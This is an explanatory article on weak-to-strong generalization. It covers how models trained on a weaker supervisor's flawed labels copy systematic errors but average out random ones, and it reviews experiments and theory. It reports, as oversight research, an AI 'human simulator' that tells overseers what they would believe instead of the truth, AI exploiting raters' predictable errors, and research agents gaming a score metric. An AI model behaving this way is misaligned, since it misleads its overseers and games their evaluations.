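# Systematic and random supervisor errors in weak-to-strong generalization

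## Learning from a flawed supervisor: what was expected before 2023

Weak-to-strong generalization is the effect in which a capable AI model, trained on the judgements of a less capable supervisor, is more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were working on how people can train AI systems whose output they can no longer check.

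Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues asked what happens when an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reader cannot reliably tell whether that code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly, so some of the reader's ratings will be wrong. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) repeats the example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

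What a model learns from such verdicts depends on how many of them are wrong. It also depends on which ones.

### The weak-to-strong setup

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues built an analogy in which a small model takes the human's place. They took a small pretrained language model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on a task using the correct answers, or ground truth. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples, and its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels. Next they trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone, without the ground truth that people supervising a superhuman model would also lack. Finally they trained the same large pretrained model on ground truth instead. Its accuracy after that training is the strong ceiling, an estimate of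 how well the large model can do the task with a faultless supervisor.

There is reason to hope that the student will outdo its teacher, because a model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether a piece of code works. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task to perform, rather than teach the skill. However, training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including the wrong ones.

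Burns and colleagues measured the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test examples and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, so its PGR is 0.5. A student at 60% scores 0, one at 90% scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

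Researchers still use the measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic, but a trial of one leading method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no significant gain. PGR measures how accurate the student is, not where the accuracy came from, and some agents raised their scores without the supervisor's help, for instance by always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers disqualified those entries.

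### Two labellers with the same error rate

Suppose two people each grade 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and 200 of the answers are long. The first grader makes 200 errors at random across all the answers. The second grades every long answer wrongly and the rest correctly. Both are 80% accurate, so a manager who looks only at accuracy cannot tell them apart.

The first grader's mistakes are random label noise, meaning that labels flip by chance, regardless of the example's content. The second grader makes systematic errors, which follow from a feature of the example and so recur on similar examples. Anyone who has watched both graders for a while can predict the second grader's next mistake but not the first's.

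A majority vote among several graders reduces the first grader's kind of error but not the second's. Five people who slip independently, like the first grader, reach a correct majority on about 94% of answers. Five people like the second are still right on only 80%, because they all fail on the same 200. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same pattern in data mined from scientific papers. Independent sources outvote a random error, but a systematic error can become the local majority, and then no purely statistical detector can separate it from the truth.

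Real labellers make both random and systematic errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes random error to ambiguous texts and inconsistent judgement. Its examples of systematic error are a language model misclassifying certain topics or doing worse on particular linguistic styles.

Specialists in label noise use finer categories. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls noise "completely at random" if the chance of a mistake is the same for every example. Noise is, confusingly, "at random" if that chance depends only on the true class. For example, a grader of handwritten digits may often mistake a 7 for a 1, whatever the particular 7 looks like. Noise is "not at random" if the chance also depends on the features of the individual example, as it does for a grader who fails on long answers.

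### The case for optimism: networks that shrug off wrong labels

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) gave machine-learning researchers a reassuring precedent. The team trained image classifiers on data to which they had added randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, so that wrong labels vastly outnumbered right ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still classified 91% of clean test images correctly after training with 100 random labels for each correct one. Since some random labels are right by chance, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network kept 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one.

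The proposed explanation was that random errors mostly cancel out. A network adjusts to the average of many examples at a time, so the effects of random wrong labels roughly cancel while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. More noise means the network needs more correct labels. With ten random labels per correct one, it needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, and with fifty it needed 10,000.

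Real mistakes are seldom so evenly spread, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased noise. They used 20 noisy labels per correct one and, for each digit, made one wrong label more common than the others. They skewed the noise towards digits that networks easily confuse, towards digits that networks rarely confuse, or in a random order. The skew made little difference over most of the range. Accuracy collapsed only when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, falling from near 90% to about 50%, which is roughly what choosing at random between two equally common labels would give.

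The experiment stopped at the point where a wrong label was as common as the correct one, so it never tested a digit for which a wrong label was more common. The noise could depend on the true digit but not on the image itself, so a neat 4 and a scrawled 4 were equally likely to be mislabeled. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who fails on long or hard answers.

In later work on label noise, *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) examined Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text. Chen, Ye and colleagues calculated that if the labelling mistakes depended only on the true class, a network's predictions would mismatch the given labels on at least 38% of unseen photographs. They trained a network on half of the photographs, and its predictions mismatched the labels on only 16% of the other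 half. The probability of such a result under the class-only assumption was below 10^−21250. The network had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes on photographs it had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then created errors of this kind by training a network on correct labels, identifying the images it found hardest to tell from another class, and flipping those images' labels. On MNIST, a standard classifier reached 94% accuracy when they flipped 10% of the labels this way and 66% when they flipped 40%. At equal error rates, networks fitted these labels more easily than uniformly random ones, but their best test accuracy was lower. The 66% is well below the 91% reached in the earlier experiment with a hundred random labels for every correct one, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable. In the earlier experiment, every image also appeared once with its right label, and Chen and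 colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training, when the network had had time to memorise the bad labels.

Human labeling errors tend to depend on the example being labeled. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human annotations of the CIFAR images with synthetic noise and found the human errors harder to learn from at the same error rate, because people tend to mislabel misleading and ambiguous pictures. Many of the available remedies did not account for this. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that work on robust loss functions and loss correction largely assumed that errors are independent of an example's features.

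*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that explains when learning from noisy labels works and when it fails. The condition holds for an example if the labeller is more likely to give the correct label than any other. Where it holds, ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to the best that any method can guarantee. Where it does not, the labels carry no usable signal about the right answer, and more data will not remove the resulting error without further assumptions. The grader who slips at random meets the condition on every answer, since the right verdict always has an 80% chance, while the other grader fails it on every long answer.

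### The case for pessimism: predicting the teacher

Alignment theorists instead assumed that the student could predict its teacher, and asked what training would then select for.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. A person watching the video cannot distinguish this from a diamond that really is safe, but the predictor must in some way represent the tampering to forecast the video. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from human labellers.

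Two different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the room. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that. The two give the same answer when the labeller is right. When the labeller makes a predictable mistake, the human simulator matches the label, and training penalises the direct translator for being correct. Random mistakes don't give the human simulator this advantage, because it cannot predict them.

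Christiano and colleagues wrote that learning the direct translator "in some sense" requires zero systematic error, but they did not think this was the hardest part of the problem. They saw several promising remedies, such as penalising only answers that a human confidently judges to be wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how the human might be mistaken. They also expected that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. They worried more that the direct translator and the human simulator score equally when the labels are perfect, so nothing guarantees that training will find the direct translator. They reasoned about worst cases, treating a single plausible scenario in which a training method fails as a reason to look for a better one, and did not forecast how often real models would become human simulators.

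Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was far less guarded in 2022. In point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a model that learns to predict their ratings as well as possible will therefore learn the errors too, and will correctly expect high scores for the cases that fool people. A powerful AI that searches for whatever scores highest will then find and pursue those cases, which he expects to kill the raters. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but did not train anything against them, so their experiments bear only on his claim that models learn the raters' errors.

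The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. A labeller who calls a 4 a 9 more often than any other wrong digit is making a predictable error, but Rolnick and colleagues found that this did little damage as long as "4" remained the most common label for images of 4s. A predictable error therefore does serious damage only when it is the labeller's usual answer on the examples where it occurs. A person looking at a doctored camera picture makes this kind of error, because they will say every time that the diamond is safe.

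Neither the theorists nor the label-noise researchers could predict what a large pretrained model would do with a limited number of flawed labels. The theorists had reasoned about an ideal predictor of the teacher, and the label-noise researchers had mostly used image classifiers that had little to learn from besides the labels. Burns and colleagues cited the human simulator as a reason for concern, and they classed their weak supervisors' errors as dependent on the example and therefore much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

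Even so, their students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On language tasks, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, students usually recovered only about 10%. The authors suspected that results depend heavily on how easily a student can imitate its supervisor's errors, and they tested this separately in an appendix.

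## The 2023 experiments: same error rate, different mistakes

An odd pattern in the main results prompted the appendix. As expected, students trained on flawed labels copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. But the largest students copied the fewest, even though they had the most capacity to learn them.

### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues measured how much the student copied its supervisor using student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. After plain training on weak labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, and for models of every size.

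If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two must share some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and the student gives the same answer on 80. Even if the student matches all 70 correct answers, the other 10 matches are mistakes. In that case the student still does better than its supervisor, because it answers the other 20 questions correctly and gets 90 right.

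Students also copied more of their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. In reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors became more accurate at first and then less accurate, well before they had finished a single pass through the data (an epoch). A model normally overfits by memorising individual training examples, which takes repeated passes. These students were instead learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes, and those patterns carried over to examples they had never seen. Students only slightly larger than their supervisors typically kept improving.

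To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy against ground truth peaked. Stopping there added about 0.05 to the PGR in reward modelling and about 0.15 on language tasks. This was only a diagnostic, because a real supervisor has no ground truth to check against. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work on openly available models, pointed out that weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not being too good at the task it is trained on.

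Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and the difference was greatest on examples the supervisor got wrong. A large student could lose accuracy during training and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small one. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because they had trained all the students to match the weak labels.

They suspected that the result was peculiar to their supervisors. Large pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data, because pretraining did not teach them to predict what a small model gets wrong. Human errors could be easier to fit, since a model trained on human text has had much practice predicting what people say. The researchers therefore built supervisors whose mistakes were easy to imitate, to see whether students would turn into something like the human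 simulator. They reported three such experiments in Appendix E, which became Appendix G in the version published at ICML 2024.

### A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly

The simplest test used linear probes. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called features. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes/no answer. Training changes only these weights, not the language model.

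Burns and colleagues took features for SciQ, a set of science questions, from a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Their weak supervisors were probes that could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, and the students were probes that could use more, up to the full list. A student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked, so all of the supervisor's errors were imitable. The researchers trained each supervisor on 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then had it label another 13,000 for the student.

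The supervisors ranged in accuracy from 57.6% with 10 features to 84.5% with 1,000. Their students were not substantially more accurate, although the extra features contained the information needed to improve. The students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct, which means that the students had learned the errors. Agreement fell short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training method slightly penalised large weights.

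For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as each supervisor's labels (57.6%, 70%, 75.8%, 80.3% and 84.5%). Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. At 57.6%, about 5,500 of 13,000 labels are wrong. The correct labels outnumber them by only about 2,000, but that was enough for the students to outperform their labels, as Rolnick and colleagues' image classifiers did.

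A third set of labels contained both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues added random noise, at levels of up to 0.1, to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was 80.3% accurate. Flipping a tenth of those labels lowers their accuracy to about 74%. The student, which could use every feature, recovered to roughly 80%, close to the supervisor's accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

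This explains why a student can be more accurate than its labels and still repeat its supervisor's systematic errors. If a person's labels are 74% correct because of a consistent misunderstanding and some carelessness, the student might avoid the careless errors but learn the misunderstanding. In the wider experiments, deliberately adding noise to the weak labels made students match the labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy.

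The test covers one dataset and one model's features, and a probe cannot change those features as full training can. On other tasks, however, Burns and colleagues found similar trends with probes and full training. The dependence on the student also has a mathematical basis, at least for linear students. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's error is twice as large in one case as in the other, depending on which errors the student can represent.

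### Six labellers with one error rate

Burns and colleagues next trained language models on several sets of labels for the same task. One set came from an ordinary weak model. To make each of the other five, they took the correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match that model's error rate:

- **Random:** they flipped labels on randomly chosen examples.
- **Longest prompts:** they flipped labels on the examples with the most characters.
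- **Shortest prompts:** they flipped labels on the examples with the fewest characters.
- **Ceiling model unconfident:** they flipped labels where the strong model trained on ground truth was least sure of its answer.
- **Ceiling model confidently correct:** they flipped labels where that same model was right and most sure of it.

The labellers that flip by length resemble the grader who gets every long answer wrong. To copy such a labeller, a student has to work out the right answer, check the length of the prompt, and reverse the answer if the prompt is long (or short), all of which a capable student can do. The labeller that flips confidently correct examples creates a different difficulty, because its labels contradict the student's answers on the questions that a strong model finds easiest.

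The authors plotted PGR for all six labellers on three datasets, which they left unnamed for confidentiality. Every set of labels contained the same share of errors, but PGR differed widely between labellers. Students trained on labels with random flips generalized well. The authors drew the bars on a scale from −1 to 1 but gave no exact scores.

A student that copies its labels perfectly scores 0, so a negative score means that the student is less accurate than its labels. If the labels are 70% accurate and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student at 60% scores −0.5, and a student at 50%, which is chance on these balanced yes/no tasks, scores −1. A student can score below 0 by learning the labeller's mistake too broadly. If the labeller is wrong on the longest 30% of prompts and the student learns to answer incorrectly on the longest 40%, the student is only 60% accurate even if it gets every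 other prompt right.

The researchers also tracked agreement over two epochs of training, separately for examples with correct and incorrect labels. Students trained on the weak model's labels often generalized beyond their supervisor at first, then learned its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much sooner. When the errors were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned from the correct labels without learning to predict the wrong ones.

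How soon the supervisor's errors harm the student depends on their pattern. A developer who ends training early may stop before the student learns a small model's mistakes, but has much less time if the mistakes follow a simple rule, such as one based on prompt length.

Five of the six labellers are artificial, and real supervisors rarely fail on exactly the longest examples. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared random label flips with a real model's mistakes. They labelled medical images with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions. They then made a second set of labels by flipping correct ones at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate, and trained small image classifiers on each set along with some expert labels. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random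 negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On slides of lymph-node tissue, where both sets of labels were wrong 27.2% of the time, classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored about 0.85 and those trained on labels with random flips scored about 0.95. On images of skin lesions, with ten expert labels added, the scores were 0.59 and 0.78. On chest X-rays, with 100 expert labels, the classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did better, scoring 0.62 against 0.58.

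The X-ray task covers 15 findings, most of them rare. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 36 true cases marked and adds about 269 false ones. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers used that judgment as the label for every condition. These labels are crude, but the X-rays they mark are still more likely to show a given condition. Random errors cancel only if there are enough labels, and 5,000 weak labels were probably too few for such rare conditions. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones at the same rate. The student classifiers were much smaller than BiomedCLIP, so Xu and colleagues were testing how error patterns affect students in general, not how a strong student learns from a weak supervisor.

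### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

If students lose accuracy by copying mistakes, one remedy is to give them a reason to disagree. The confidence loss does this by adding a term to training that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. Burns and colleagues defined it as

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" on example x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from its target. The weight α determines how much the student's rounded prediction counts.

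With the confidence loss, the student in effect trains towards a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and its own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. If the student had already learned to imitate the supervisor and gave "yes" only 0.2, its answer would round to 0 and the target would be 0.075. The confidence loss therefore strengthens the student's current prediction, whether or not it is right.

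Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the weak labels had the most influence at the start. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", to match the balance of their datasets. This usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases.

On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched its supervisor's labels. Overfitting also shrank when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Using ground truth instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training then added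 about 0.05 to the PGR, compared with 0.15 under plain training.

The method made small students slightly worse, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the research that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data, the reward-modelling task. Across the six labellers, how much it helped depended on the pattern of errors, although it could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

Later results with smaller models have been modest. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI noted that Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at about this scale, so the result does not contradict the large gains with GPT-4. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2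 series models. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which tested properties related to trustworthiness, students tended to get worse as the weight on the confidence loss increased.

The similarity between student and supervisor may also matter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applied the confidence loss to 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, and students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. This may be because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and a student that already shares an error has no better answer to be confident in. But similarity depended mostly on the task, so other differences between tasks could explain the result.

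### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as they could. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" when the weak label called for it. A student could then match its supervisor on every example by repeating the word in the prompt, without learning anything about when the supervisor makes mistakes.

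| | Original tasks, average PGR | Weak label in the prompt, average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain training, students gained essentially nothing over their supervisors. The added sentence gave the student an easier way to predict the labels than answering the question, and training favoured it. The sentence did not make the questions harder or the labels less accurate.

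The confidence loss barely changed the average across the nine tasks in the published figure, but its effect varied widely from task to task. Several tasks still showed a real gain, but most did not, perhaps because students had begun repeating the supervisor's answers before the loss reached full strength. Once that happens, the loss rewards students for repeating those answers more confidently.

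In this deliberately extreme setup, the supervisor's verdict was in the prompt during both training and testing, whereas a student of human supervisors would usually have to predict the verdict from the question alone. The near-zero score is therefore the expected result when the student can read the verdict instead of predicting it. Large students had trouble fitting the mistakes of Burns and colleagues' ordinary weak supervisors, which puts those supervisors much closer to the other extreme, where verdicts are hard to predict. Researchers disagree about where human supervisors fall in this range.

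## Why students average out random errors and copy predictable ones

A classifier learns from its training labels how likely each label is, given what it can detect about an example. It then answers with the most likely label. Random and systematic errors change those likelihoods in different ways.

### Which label is likelier

Take a yes/no task, and let p be the probability that the correct label for an example is "yes". On a clear-cut question p is 0 or 1, and on an ambiguous one it lies in between. Suppose the labeller flips each correct label with probability η, whatever the example contains. A "yes" label can then arise in two ways. Either the correct label was "yes" and the labeller left it alone, which has probability p(1 − η), or it was "no" and the labeller flipped it, which has probability (1 − p)η. Adding the two gives

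P(label is "yes") = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

If η is below 1/2, this probability rises with p and equals 1/2 exactly when p does, so the more likely answer stays the same after the flips. With η at 0.3, a question whose answer is certainly "yes" gets a "yes" label 70% of the time, so the student is less confident but still answers correctly.

Now suppose the labeller flips every label in a set of examples that the student can recognise, such as all the long answers. On that set the probability of a "yes" label is 1 − p, so the more likely label is wrong. The best possible predictor of the labels is therefore wrong on the whole set, and more data makes the student more confident in the wrong labels.

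A student can copy a systematic error only if it can recognise the inputs that the supervisor mislabels, so one student can copy an error that another corrects. For example, if the supervisor mislabels long answers, which make up a fifth of the data, and the student cannot detect length or anything correlated with it, the errors are effectively random for the student. It then corrects them as it would correct random flips.

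Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong and the strong ceiling is 100%, which leaves 30 points to recover. An ideal student, with unlimited data and the ability to recognise every systematic error, would score as follows:

| Wrong labels | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points random | 100% | 30/30 = 1 |
| 20 points systematic, 10 random | 80% | 10/30 = 1/3 |
| 30 points systematic | 70% | 0/30 = 0 |

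The middle row resembles the mixed condition in the SciQ experiment, where the student removed the added noise and kept the supervisor's own errors.

Real students have limited data, and random noise makes them need more of it. If a student treats 11 examples as equivalent and 30% of their labels are randomly flipped, the majority label is wrong about 8% of the time. With 21 examples, this falls to under 3%. But if the flip rate is 45%, the majority of 11 labels is wrong about 37% of the time. A neural network pools evidence from examples that it represents in similar ways, although it doesn't literally count votes.

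### Mistakes that a student cannot fit

The derivation makes the main results of 2023 look puzzling. The supervisors in those experiments were models, and a trained model's preferred answer to a given text is always the same. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that no random process corrupts such labels. Each example's label is either right or wrong, so its flip probability is always 0 or 1. A student that could recognise every example its supervisor gets wrong would copy those errors and gain nothing, yet most students did improve on their supervisors.

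Lang and colleagues argue that a student corrects a supervisor's error when it cannot fit that error without also getting similar, correctly labelled examples wrong. They illustrate this with a crude supervisor for film reviews, which labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It would therefore label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive.

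A student whose only input is which words a review contains can copy this rule exactly, by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. A student built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into numbers reflecting its meaning, can copy it less easily. SentenceBERT gives "an incredible waste of two hours" similar numbers to "a horrible waste of two hours", which the rule labels correctly. A simple classifier can hardly give the two opposite labels, so copying the rule's mistake on the first would mean getting many correctly labelled reviews wrong.

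The formal version starts by giving each example a neighbourhood of similar examples, such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an example if it gives that example and all its neighbours the same answer. Take the examples of one class, say the negative reviews, and call them "good" if their weak label is right and "bad" if it is wrong. The class satisfies the expansion condition with factor c if, for every sufficiently large group U of good examples that the student answers correctly and robustly,

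P(neighbours of U | bad) > c · P(U | good)

If c is 0.8 and U contains 60% of the good examples, for instance, the neighbours of U include more than 48% of the bad ones. A robust student carries its correct answers over to those neighbours, even though their weak labels are wrong. Lang and colleagues' bound on the student's true error rate within the class is

true error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] · r + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

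Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, r is the share of examples where the student is not robust, and d is the share where it disagrees with the weak label. The bound applies only if α is below 1/2 and the examples where the student is not robust or disagrees with the weak label make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class.

Suppose α is 0.3, c is 1, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 30% of the labels. The bound is then 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15, half the supervisor's error rate. Without the expansion condition, the error would only be guaranteed to be at most α + d, or 60%.

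The bound also implies that a robust student cannot copy the weak labels perfectly. A student that matched every weak label would have a true error of α, but when d and r are both zero, the bound is α(1 − 3c/2), which is lower than α whenever c is above zero.

Lang and colleagues tested the condition on IMDb film reviews, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to generate neighbours. Among negative reviews, 11% of the weak labels were wrong and the measured c was 0.85. The SentenceBERT student's error rate was 4% in the worst of five training runs, within the bound of 5%. Among positive reviews, 33% of the weak labels were wrong and the measured c was 0.50. The student's worst error rate was 35%, so it corrected nothing overall. Checking every possible group of examples is computationally infeasible, so the researchers checked only the groups produced by students they had trained, and the true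 values of c may be lower.

Robustness also helps explain the 2023 results with artificial labellers. A student that has learned to reverse its answer on long prompts is not robust, because padding a prompt with extra words can change its answer. When the prompt included the weak label, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" was enough to change the answer. In such cases r is large and the guarantee no longer holds.

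### What disagreement with the labels is worth

In Lang and colleagues' bound, disagreement with the weak labels counts against the student. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), show that it can instead measure the student's gain. They studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Under their assumptions,

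student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies the supervisor's labels perfectly has zero misfit, so it isn't guaranteed to improve on the supervisor.

In the geometric proof, every possible set of predictions is a point, and squared error is the squared distance between points. The predictions the student can learn form a region that contains the truth. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the weak labels. If the region is convex, meaning that any blend of two learnable functions is also learnable, the lines from that point to the weak labels and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

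Disagreement is a good sign only if the student has come as close to the labels as it can, because a student that has barely trained also disagrees with them. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of their result for students that can only approximate the truth and see a finite number of examples. This version adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of examples grows.

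*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirements that the region be convex and contain the truth. Its result holds on average over training runs and includes a remainder that can cancel the gain. For squared error, the remainder vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Averaging cancels errors that vary between supervisors but keeps errors they all share.

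### Errors that pass through and errors that do not

Misfit measures the size of the gain, but not which errors the student has dropped. Li and Cai provide an exact formula for a student that, like Charikar and colleagues', settles on the learnable function nearest to its labels. Their student is linear, so it can also learn any weighted sum of functions that it can learn. Its average squared error is

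‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the true function, which gives the correct answer for every example.
- e is the supervisor's error, so the weak labels are f + e.
- P keeps the part of a function that the student can represent.
- Q keeps the rest, so Pe and Qe add up to e.
- ‖ ‖² is the average of the squared values over all examples.

The first term is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, which it would miss even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, which it copies in full. The supervisor's own error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². The student therefore beats its supervisor only when ‖Qe‖², the error it filters out, is larger than ‖Qf‖². If the student can represent the whole truth, ‖Qf‖² is zero and the student's gain over the supervisor equals the misfit.

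Li and Cai's example has two supervisors and a student with ‖Qf‖² = 2. One supervisor has a squared error of 8 and the other a squared error of 2, so their average is 5. In the "filterable" case the student cannot represent the larger error, and in the "imitable" case it can:

| Case and supervisor | Supervisor's error | Part the student can represent | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filterable, first supervisor | 8 | 0 | 2 |
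| Filterable, second supervisor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Imitable, first supervisor | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Imitable, second supervisor | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The average student error is 3 in the filterable case and 6 in the imitable case. In the filterable case, the student does better with the less accurate supervisor. Its error is 2 after learning from the supervisor with an error of 8, and 4 after learning from the one with an error of 2.

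A developer cannot distinguish these cases using the supervisors' answers alone, because the weak labels stay the same if the truth changes and the supervisor's error changes by the opposite amount. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which each supervisor and student makes the same predictions in both. In one world, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Without further assumptions, the developer needs some ground truth to tell which world they are in.

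The features a student has learned also change during training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the student a little after each example. These students first learn the features that vary most across the data, and they copy the supervisor's errors along those features in full. Errors along features they have not yet learned shrink by a factor of order δ², where δ, a number below 1/2, sets the cutoff between learned and unlearned features.

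The longer a student trains, the more features it learns and the more of the supervisor's error it inherits. If training stops too soon, the student has learned too little of the truth, so the best stopping point lies in between. This fits the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, in which students' accuracy rose and then fell during training.

Wu and colleagues also considered supervisors that cannot represent a feature the truth depends on. A student that can represent the feature still learns to ignore it from the weak labels. The student then does worse than it would with ground truth labels, even with unlimited data.

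### Much stronger students with unlimited data

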